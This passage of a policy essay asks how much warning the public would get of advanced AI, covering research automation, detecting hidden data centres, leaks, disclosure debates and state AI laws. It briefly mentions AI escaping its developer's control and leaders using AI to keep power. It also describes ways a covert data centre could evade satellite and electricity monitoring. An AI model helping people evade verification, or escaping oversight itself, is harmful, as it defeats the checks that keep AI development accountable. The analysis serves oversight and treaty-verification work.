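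The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and research requires more than their labour, so the true figure may be well below 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and early models helped very little. Each new point may now help more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but do not rule out that it soon will be.

The feedback shows signs of strengthening. In tests at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth in use doesn't measure how much the company benefits from AI.

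Anthropic's index of research automation has also risen steeply. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the total time would fall to 74% of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Claude presumably also helps with the other 74%, but Anthropic's staff still have to supervise it and wait for experiments. The rise from 1% to 26% is therefore better evidence of where research is heading than of its current speed.

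Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. In a small study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an outstanding record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark knows more about the state of the technology than most forecasters, but his company sells it.

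### Whether weaker systems would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that people would see powerful AI coming. Before anyone builds an extremely capable system, somebody will build a slightly less capable one that is already useful enough to have visible effects. Likewise, an AI system that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it.

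So far he has largely been right. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, AI progress over the past decade has been publicly visible and relatively predictable. Weaker coding assistants existed for years before the models that now lead a quarter of Anthropic's research. *State of play of AI progress*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, also predicts gradual change. It says AI will become reliable at many tasks it now manages only occasionally, but won't become superhuman enough in any field to transform that field. The 2026 results in mathematics and computer security fit the second part of that prediction poorly.

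Christiano's argument shows that weaker systems will exist, but not that the public will see them in time. If a company always reveals its models six months late and its software doubles every six months, the public is always one doubling behind. In the r = 2 case, where each doubling is faster than the last, the public would be more than two doublings behind by the end of the fourth. An observer would see steady improvement and might reasonably feel well informed, even as the gap between the company's best models and the ones it had revealed kept growing.

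The public could also draw the wrong conclusion from the weaker systems it sees. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful throughout the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Progress inside AI companies could then accelerate while most firms noticed little, and anyone watching productivity or employment statistics for a warning would not find one. The gap between narrow and broad capabilities might also close quickly if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to learn new tasks from very few examples.

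### Whether AI could have a Trinity test

Everyone who watched the Trinity test knew within seconds that the bomb worked. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a self-sustaining chain reaction would be feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Fermi's team could follow their reaction on neutron counters, but no instrument measures r. A company would have to infer from months of test scores and staff surveys that it had crossed the threshold. It might find that it had done so only briefly, in one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

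Kokotajlo's milestone is no easier to date, because a company reaches it when it would rather lose its engineers than its AI, and it can do so without ever having to make that choice.

A dramatic event, such as a famous proof or a serious attack, could still persuade the public that something had changed. But such an event shows what an AI system can do on one occasion, and it may come long after the system was first able to do it. The steps with the clearest dates are decisions inside companies, such as Anthropic's decision to let its staff start using Mythos Preview in February 2026, or a company's first decision to let a model start large experiments without a person's approval.

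## What outsiders can observe of an unannounced AI system

Outsiders can look at a company's data centres, read what it publishes, listen to its current and former staff, and extrapolate from the models it has already released. The data centres are the easiest of these to observe, but they reveal the least about any particular model. Outsiders can't see the company finish training a model or let its staff start using it.

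### Data centres and electricity

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the research institute looks for large chillers in satellite images and uses building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. Natural gas turbines were another clue at Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, xAI had installed them across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

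*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) ranks Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. Researchers often measure the size of data centres in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, Colossus 2 has enough power for roughly 730,000.

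Observers get long notice of new computing capacity. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks begin operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction starts. Someone who follows construction in 2026 can therefore estimate how much computing power a company will have in 2027.

These estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI also misses some smaller and more obscure sites, and its images don't show who is using a data centre or how heavily. Companies publish some locations, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that public lists vary in completeness and accuracy.

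Even a perfect estimate of capacity would not reveal what a company had trained. The computing that goes into a model is

training computing = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data center holds and look up how fast each one is, but they have to guess how much of that speed training achieves and how long a run lasts. Suppose 730,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of that speed. In 100 days, the chips could complete one training run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, complete five runs of 5 × 10^26, or do no training and only answer customers' questions. The building would look much the same from above in each case.

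There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the computing used to train the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. An estimate would be only a limited guide to a model's capabilities, because better algorithms each year let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model.

### What companies no longer publish

AI companies used to publish much more about how they built their models. The opinion article *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that in 2020 OpenAI described the structure, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail. In 2022 Google published detailed *scaling laws*, which relate a model's abilities to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. These examples suggest a trend towards secrecy but don't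 show how large it is.

Flerov inferred an atomic programme from missing journal articles because physicists had until then published regularly on fission. AI companies now routinely withhold most of their important methods, so one more unpublished result leaves no obvious gap. An expert might still notice that a team had stopped publishing on its usual subject, but the team may be protecting a product, or its project may have failed.

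### What staff reveal

Of these sources, only employees can describe what an unreleased model does. Mills's report on the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI relied on insiders. But the public has to trust that anonymous sources have understood and described a model correctly.

Resignations and open letters usually contain less technical information. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. He was judging the company, not reporting a new capability. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 signatories in July 2026. That number is good evidence of how many people are worried, but not of whether any of them has seen an unreleased model do something new.

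Kokotajlo expects staff to become a poorer source of warning. In his essay for AI Futures Project, he predicts that companies will divide their staff into more isolated groups, and that advanced AI will let them do research with fewer people. He contrasts this with Dragonfly and Maven, which Google employees helped bring to public attention in 2018. Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and Maven was a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the kind of project he fears, only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI was trustworthy.

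The Manhattan Project gives a rough idea of how likely a small group is to leak. At the Army's recorded rate of about one leak for every 330 people, a group of 50 would produce 0.15 leaks on average, which means about a one in seven chance of any leak. The true chance might be much higher, because most of the Army's cases were accidents, while a researcher alarmed by a new model would also have a reason to leak deliberately.

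Kokotajlo also thinks a company's leaders would tell the White House about the project, partly to protect themselves. A president who already supported the project might then see a whistleblower as a traitor, even one with legal protection.

### Predicting a model from public tests

Outsiders can also estimate an unreleased model's general capability from the trend in released ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If companies wait three to nine months before announcing a capability, as Kokotajlo guessed, the best unannounced model should be about 3.5 to 10.5 points ahead of the best public one. A lead of 10.5 points is about two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

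This method assumes that progress inside companies continues at the pace outsiders have already seen, so the forecast would be too low if automating AI research had recently sped up a company's progress. An overall score is also a poor guide to particular abilities. The olympiad result of July 2025 surprised many researchers at OpenAI, who had much better information than the public. A trend stops being useful when the tests become too easy, as Anthropic found with Model 2.

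### Hidden from rivals or from the public

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country could not hide a national project to build superintelligence from its rivals. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and foreign spies could get inside the companies involved.

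"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that any state that makes a bid for sole control of advanced AI will provoke sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and argues that the prospect of sabotage would discourage such bids. The threat is credible only if the rivals would notice the bid in time to sabotage it.

Kokotajlo expects AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task to remain "a closely guarded secret for some months". He makes an exception if the system has to learn from millions of conversations with customers, because that would be hard to conceal.

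The two positions are closer than they look, because Kokotajlo is mainly predicting what the public will know, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are predicting what a rival state will know. Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out, just as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb before most of Congress did. If both are right, secrecy would not keep the system hidden from the foreign government it was meant to exclude, but it would still deprive the public of warning.

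The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* is strongest on whether outsiders can detect that a programme exists. Satellites can reveal an enormous data centre, but a rival would need spies or stolen files to learn whether the AI inside had reached some threshold. These may be easy to obtain. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found serious weaknesses in American sites, including vulnerability to an attack that might cost $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

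The same report suggests that delays in Chinese shipments of generators and transformers for American data centres could be an indirect sign to outsiders. China might delay these shipments if it believed the United States was close to superintelligence. Customers would notice the longer waits and could learn something about what Chinese officials believed, although an ordinary shortage would look the same at first.

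### The chance of finding a covert data centre

A company can run an unannounced model in a data centre that everyone knows about, so it has no need to hide the building. A government that had signed an agreement to limit AI might try to hide a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the size of a hidden data centre affects outsiders' ability to find it, measuring size by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

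| Computing power, in H100s | Electricity | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

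A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of cooling towers on such a small building stands out. In one test, a program that searched satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities down to about 10 megawatts, but they acknowledge that this figure depends on a single study.

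It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares possible hiding places. An underwater site would be hard to find once built, but a large training run requires a lot of hands-on maintenance. An ordinary industrial building would be much easier to run, and its deliveries and staff would attract little attention. A government might even avoid the electricity grid by using naval reactors, since those on some aircraft carriers produce about as much power as 100,000 H100s need.

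Better algorithms will make unannounced AI systems harder to find. If the computing needed for a dangerous capability falls to a third each year, a capability that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 3,700 in three years. A data centre with that many chips is well below the size that outsiders can reliably find in satellite images.

Investigators can also trace the chips. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has located the buildings that house 15% and identified the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

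AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what governments could do together. Its *Plan A* imagines a deal in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and use manufacturers' sales records to find existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of these chips. That figure is a share of chips, not the chance of catching a cheat. The remaining 1.5% of today's chips would be about 300,000, enough for three sites of 100,000 each. The forecasters calculate that a secret project with only those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which would give inspectors a long time to find it.

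Nobody appears to have published an overall probability of detecting a covert AI project. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on how separate the methods of detection are. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a site independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

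1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

A disguised factory with its own generator could go unnoticed in both satellite images and electricity records, so the chance of detecting it would depend mostly on informants.

### Whether people would act on the signs

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, argued that even visible signs might not lead people to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 38% of the time in groups of three. In Yudkowsky's view, people in a group see others apparently calm and don't want to look foolish.

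In a passage reprinted in the blog post *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that nobody will lose face by leaving. He thought there would be no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. He also didn't expect experts to supply one, because even leading scientists often think a technology is decades away when it is only a few years off. Less than four years before Fermi started a nuclear chain reaction, for example, he had thought one unlikely.

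People have suggested many events as alarms for AGI, including victories at chess and Go. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* explains that a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad would count as one only if people widely agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement when OpenAI's model reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so people could treat it as an impressive result in mathematics and carry on as before.

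Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), questioning whether embarrassment explains the experiment, since a student who sees two calm people may reasonably conclude that the smoke is harmless. She also doubted that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described, because people often ignore them. In her view, evidence and discussion can build up until a group acts, without any single decisive signal.

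The events of 2026 give each of them some support. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* expressed concern in public without first agreeing that AGI had arrived, and each new name made it less embarrassing for the next person to sign. But when employees' fears about unreleased models became public that November, some commentators dismissed them as scaremongering.

Both essays are mainly about evidence that many people can see. If a company tells only a few dozen employees about a new model, they may be the only people who can raise the alarm. Each would have to decide whether to do so while watching colleagues who seemed calm, much like the students in the experiment.

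## Arguments for and against announcing an early success

Suppose a few dozen employees of an AI company know that a new model can do something no earlier model could. If they announce it immediately, the public has more time to prepare, but rivals and criminals find out too. Whether the company should announce it depends largely on how those groups would respond.

### The case for keeping quiet

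Four arguments against announcing appear below, each with the main reply to it.

| Premises | Conclusion | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals hold back because they doubt the goal is within reach. News of a success removes the doubt. | An announcement makes rivals invest more and succeed sooner. | Rivals may have no doubts left, or may already be investing all they can. |
| Developers cut corners on safety when a rival is close. News of a success shows rivals how close they are. | An announcement makes a dangerous race more likely. | Rivals who learn they are far behind may compete less, and rivals who know nothing may fear the worst. |
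| Criminals look for new capabilities to exploit. News of a success shows them what to look for. | An announcement brings attacks forward. | Knowing that a model exists does not let anyone run it. |
| Some early results turn out to be wrong. People stop listening after false alarms. | Announcing too early weakens later warnings. | The developer can say how sure it is, or ask someone to check the result first. |

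### What rivals gain from knowing it can be done

A rival can change its plans on learning of a success even if it learns nothing about the method. Suppose a government would value a new weapon at $10 billion and a programme to build it would cost $2 billion. If its advisers give the programme a 15% chance of working, the expected return is

0.15 × 10 − 2 = −$0.5 billion

and the government stays out. If a foreign success raises the estimate to 90%, the expected return becomes $7 billion.

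Ord supports this argument with the Soviet atomic programme, which expanded in 1942 and again straight after Hiroshima. The 1942 expansion is weaker evidence because nobody had yet built a bomb. Soviet leaders had learned from spies that other governments thought one worth attempting. Their own effort stayed small, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The 1945 expansion did follow a proven success, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years and stolen designs to test a bomb, and Britain, which had worked with the Americans, took seven.

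A rival AI company could move faster, since it already owns data centres and probably has less doubt that the technology will work. In his essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. If he is right, keeping feasibility secret is much less useful in AI than it was in 1942.

Keeping the method secret matters more when a developer succeeds by a route that others have abandoned. German physicists had wrongly given up on graphite, so the news that Fermi's reactor used it might have been enough to make them measure it again. A company that wants to reveal only its success therefore has to be careful with even a one-word description of its method.

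Staying silent may not protect a company's ideas for long either. Based on the atomic programmes, Ord expects key ideas to leak from an AI project within roughly two months to two years of a breakthrough, even if the project's security matches that of Los Alamos.

### How news of a close rival affects safety

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that openness would leave the leading developer no time for safety. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, which makes the race closer. Suppose that making an AI system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise complete. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead could do it only by letting a less careful competitor overtake it. The same problem arises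 if the safe version runs a hundred times slower.

Bostrom's argument applies mainly to publishing code and scientific ideas. A company that announces a test score does not give its rivals any algorithms. Bostrom is less worried about openness about capabilities, which he thinks would help society oversee AI and adapt to it but might still intensify a race.

Formal models of races show how that could happen. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) surprisingly found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised that work, and a special case of its model explains the result.

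Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is x − s. The state with the higher performance wins and uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A state values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe success at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two.

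Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. This pays whenever

s − Δ > (1 − η)s, or equivalently s > Δ/η

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the results are:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster if it wins |
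|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 100% | 0% |

Two states that discover they are nearly equal end up taking terrible risks, and two that discover they are far apart take none.

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by setting the chance that the state with higher performance wins at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × difference in performance))

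where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is low, luck matters a great deal and cutting corners gains a state little. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that level, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

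Nobody has measured m for AI, and the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer illustrate their argument without testing it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which was close behind, hurried and launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

Leading AI companies look more like the first case. They follow one another's releases and already know they are close. They would learn little from one more announcement unless it showed that one of them had pulled ahead.

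In the newer model, states are safest when they don't know even their own capability. Companies can hardly arrange that, and trying to could do harm. The wiki entry *AI race* warns that if developers believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for rival teams to trust each other.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

Ignorance about a rival can also drive a race, as it did in 1943, when American scientists studied radioactive poisons because they feared a German attack. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) collects larger examples.

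| Race | What one side believed | What was true | What that side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany was racing to build one | Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942 | The United States built the bomb |
| Bombers, 1954–57 | The Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers | It had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever built 93 | The United States expanded its fleet to over 2,500 |
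| Long-range missiles, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union might have several hundred as early as 1959 | It had four in 1961 | The United States had about 40 by 1961 |
| Biological weapons, 1970s | The United States would cheat on the treaty banning them | It had ended its programme | The Soviet Union ran the largest such programme in history |

Secrecy has helped mistaken beliefs about rivals persist. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme left to deter, and he resigned from the Manhattan Project. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. In 1961, the American government classified its corrected estimate of Soviet missiles above top secret.

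Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had picked cases that suited his argument. Governments also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the cases as cautionary tales and had not tried to show which mistake was more common. He also pointed out that the build-ups continued after the truth became known in 1944 and 1961. Good information seems to help most before a government has committed itself.

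These cases give only limited support for announcing a success. In the three American examples, officials needed to learn that their rival had not succeeded or was not trying. A company that announces its own success does not provide that information about other companies. Requiring every developer to report certain milestones could provide it, because a company's silence would then be evidence that it had not reached them.

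Announcements also have to be credible. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet government still assumed that the United States would cheat. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to discourage the Americans, who instead built over 1,000 missiles by 1965. A company that exaggerates a result to impress investors could likewise spur its competitors to work harder.

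### Misuse and false alarms

Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he expects companies and governments to exaggerate this risk. He argues that the main foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese government, will probably find out anyway. This argument does not apply to ordinary criminals, who have no spies inside AI companies.

Announcing a capability doesn't give criminals access to the model that has it. If a company announces that its model finds flaws in banking software, banks and thieves both learn that the flaws exist, but the banks can ask the company for help, while the thieves must steal the model or wait for a similar one. An announcement does more harm when the capability doesn't depend on a restricted model, for instance if a new way of prompting makes existing public models dangerous. The company would then have a good reason to fix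 the problem before describing it.

Checking a result before announcing it helps avoid a false alarm, but it shortens the public's warning, and this matters more when large effects are close. If independent experts need two weeks to check a result and large effects are six months away, the check uses up about 8% of the possible warning. In the 21 days between the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima, it would have used up two-thirds. A developer that expects slow effects should therefore wait for the check, but one that expects rapid effects should announce a doubtful result at once and state its doubts.

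### The case for announcing

| Premises | Conclusion | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Outsiders have less reason to be optimistic. | Outsiders who know about a model can catch mistakes that its developers miss. | They need access or evidence, and a bare announcement gives them neither. |
| A small group could use very capable AI to gain power over everyone else. People cannot resist what they don't know about. | An announcement makes it harder for the group to seize power. | A government that hears the news may take control of the AI itself. |
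| Institutions need time to adapt. They can't adapt to a capability they haven't heard of. | An early announcement leaves society better prepared. | Publicity may speed up development and so reduce the time available. |
| Rival governments will learn of the success by spying. Secrecy then mainly keeps the public ignorant. | An announcement costs little and informs the people who know least. | Rivals without good spies still gain. |

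Bostrom gives two reasons why outsiders might help more with safety than with capability. A developer soon finds out if its model can't do a task, but it may get no feedback about a hidden danger, so wishful thinking about safety lasts longer. Outside researchers may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one company's product. He adds that the opposite could be true for an unusually careful developer, since the people it lets in might be less conscientious than its own staff.

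Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would lead to an intense race, which the winner would win by neglecting safety or by using AI aggressively to take power from others. The best hope seemed to be for responsible people to develop advanced AI first. In his essay for AI Futures Project, he gives three reasons for changing his mind. He now thinks the race is happening anyway. He had also treated openness as a single scale from total secrecy to publishing everything, and had overlooked the positions in between. And he had not taken the concentration of power seriously enough.

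On that last point, he no longer trusts good intentions to be enough. He imagines the leaders of a successful project fearing that they will go on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they give up power. They might ask their AI how to avoid this. Openness would leave the same few people in charge, but others would know what they were deciding and could object. He also estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into studying the models and checking the arguments that they are safe.

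Much of the case for announcing an early success depends on Kokotajlo's claim that publicity would hardly speed up the race, which nobody can test yet. He says he is not confident in his conclusions. His case for informing the public is stronger than his case that informing rivals is harmless. China's government may well have good sources inside American companies, as the Soviet Union had inside the Manhattan Project, but a smaller company or another country may not.

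Openness about capabilities gives people time to prepare, but Bostrom thinks it would also make governments more likely to nationalise AI projects, because officials could see when and where to step in. Whether nationalisation spreads power or concentrates it depends on the government. He also describes a disagreement about who should hear the news. Some experts fear that a wide public debate would delay useful technology, as they believe happened with genetically modified crops in Europe, while others think the decision is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

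### Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union

A developer can also tell its rival without telling the public, as Niels Bohr proposed in 1944. He wanted the United States and Britain to make the Soviet Union a partner in controlling the bomb before anyone used it. According to Ord, Bohr believed that world progress required science to be completely open and above national disputes. Roosevelt liked the plan and sent Bohr to persuade Churchill, who refused because he opposed any public concession, especially to the Soviets.

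Bohr's plan assumed that the Soviet Union could eventually build a bomb, which proved correct. It also assumed that Soviet leaders would be more willing to cooperate if their allies told them about the bomb than if they learned of it from an attack, which is much less certain. Belfield attributes the failure of early plans for international control partly to American lack of interest and partly to Stalin's paranoia and distrust.

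With hindsight, Ord thinks the plan risked little because Soviet spies were already obtaining the secrets. It might also have earned the Americans some trust. Because Stalin instead heard about the bomb from spies, the United States gave up much of its secret without getting any goodwill. Ord is unsure whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War, or whether it was wise given what people knew in 1944.

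The formula for the race between two states illustrates how trust could increase safety. A leader with an advantage of 0.225 can maintain a safety level of 25% if enmity is 0.9, or 50% if a partnership cuts enmity to 0.45. Bostrom likewise argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share the benefits of AI even after losing the race.

### Choosing what to disclose

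An AI company can announce a success without revealing everything behind it. It has at least four things to disclose:

| Disclosure | What the public gains | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level, such as a test score | A sense of how soon large effects may come | Proof that the level is within reach, and a measure of its own distance from it |
| Safety evidence | A chance to check the company's reasoning | Safety techniques, and perhaps hints about the method |
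| Method | Independent study by experts | A quicker way to the same capability |
| Model weights | The ability to run and study the model freely | The capability itself |

Bostrom thinks developers should share safety techniques as long as they do not give away too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He thinks timing matters when publishing methods, because ideas published many years before AI becomes dangerous will have spread by then anyway, while publishing close to that point could erase a careful leader's advantage. A company could therefore publish freely at first and stop later. But if it keeps the right to stop, rivals have little reason to believe that it will share the eventual benefits.

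Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies keep the weights from terrorists but tell the public what the latest systems can do. Once a company's models reached a certain score, it would publish its best internal results on a leaderboard. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally. The company would publish an up-to-date *safety case*, a document explaining why it believes the public is not in danger. Its employees could criticise the safety case without asking permission.

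The leaderboard would be much less risky for a company than the access. Some of the ten thousand researchers might work for rivals or collect answers to train a competing model. A smaller group chosen by an independent body would reduce this risk but catch fewer mistakes.

### An example: a score without a method

In a hypothetical case, a developer has an unreleased model that completes 80% of a set of month-long AI research projects, while the best public model completes 40%. The developer expects large effects in twelve months. It had planned to stay silent for six months but instead publishes the score immediately, with a description of the test. It does not publish its method, the weights or any safety evidence.

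Announcing an early success gives the public up to twelve months of warning instead of six. Legislators can question the company, and outside experts can judge whether the test is a good measure of research ability. None of them can tell whether the model is safe.

If a developer announces a model that scores 80%, a rival whose secret model scores 75% learns that it is only slightly behind and may skip safety tests to overtake. A rival at 45% learns that 80% is possible and may move more of its chips to AI research, but it still has to find a method. It might instead conclude that it can't catch up and start supporting limits on everyone.

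Criminals gain very little from an announcement, because they cannot run the model and a score for research projects does not help them commit fraud. However, skilled thieves learn that the company has a file worth stealing, so the company should strengthen its security before it publishes.

If the news leads rivals to bring large effects forward by *a* months, the public has 12 − *a* months of warning. If rivals bring them forward by three months, for instance, the public has nine. Announcing still gives people more warning than the planned silence as long as *a* is less than 6.

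Extra warning matters, but a hurried rival might cause those effects with a less safe model. The company could reduce that danger by privately offering its safety techniques to the rival at 75%, which is most tempted to cut corners.

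## What laws and commitments require AI companies to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, but none requires a company to tell the public about a model that only its own staff use. A company must publish a report when it releases a new model to customers. Before that, it reports confidentially to a state agency. The European Union's rules can apply earlier, but the disclosures they require also go mainly to officials.

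How much warning a rule can give depends on whether it applies before release, what triggers it, who learns the information and how soon.

| Rule | Before release? | Trigger | Who learns | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: launch report | No | Giving a model to a third party for use | The public | By the day of launch |
| State laws: internal-use summary | Yes | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state agency | Every three months, or on another schedule |
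| State laws: incident report | Yes | A "critical safety incident" | A state agency | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Illinois: audit | Yes | The calendar, from 2028 | The auditor, then the public in redacted form | Once a year |
| EU AI Act: notification | Yes, though its reach over purely internal models is disputed | Training that will pass 10^25 operations | The European Commission | Two weeks |
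| EU code of practice: model report | Shortly before | Putting a model on the market | The Commission's AI Office | By launch |
| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Yes | A planned public release | The federal government | Up to a month before release |

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

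A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new model. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes lending it to outsiders mainly for testing. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners would presumably count as deployment, since they used it to secure their own software. But a company's own staff could use a model for years without triggering a public report.

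The legislature considered a stricter bill. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a provision in the August 2025 version on publishing assessments of internal use. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the final amendments removed those assessments from public disclosure, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

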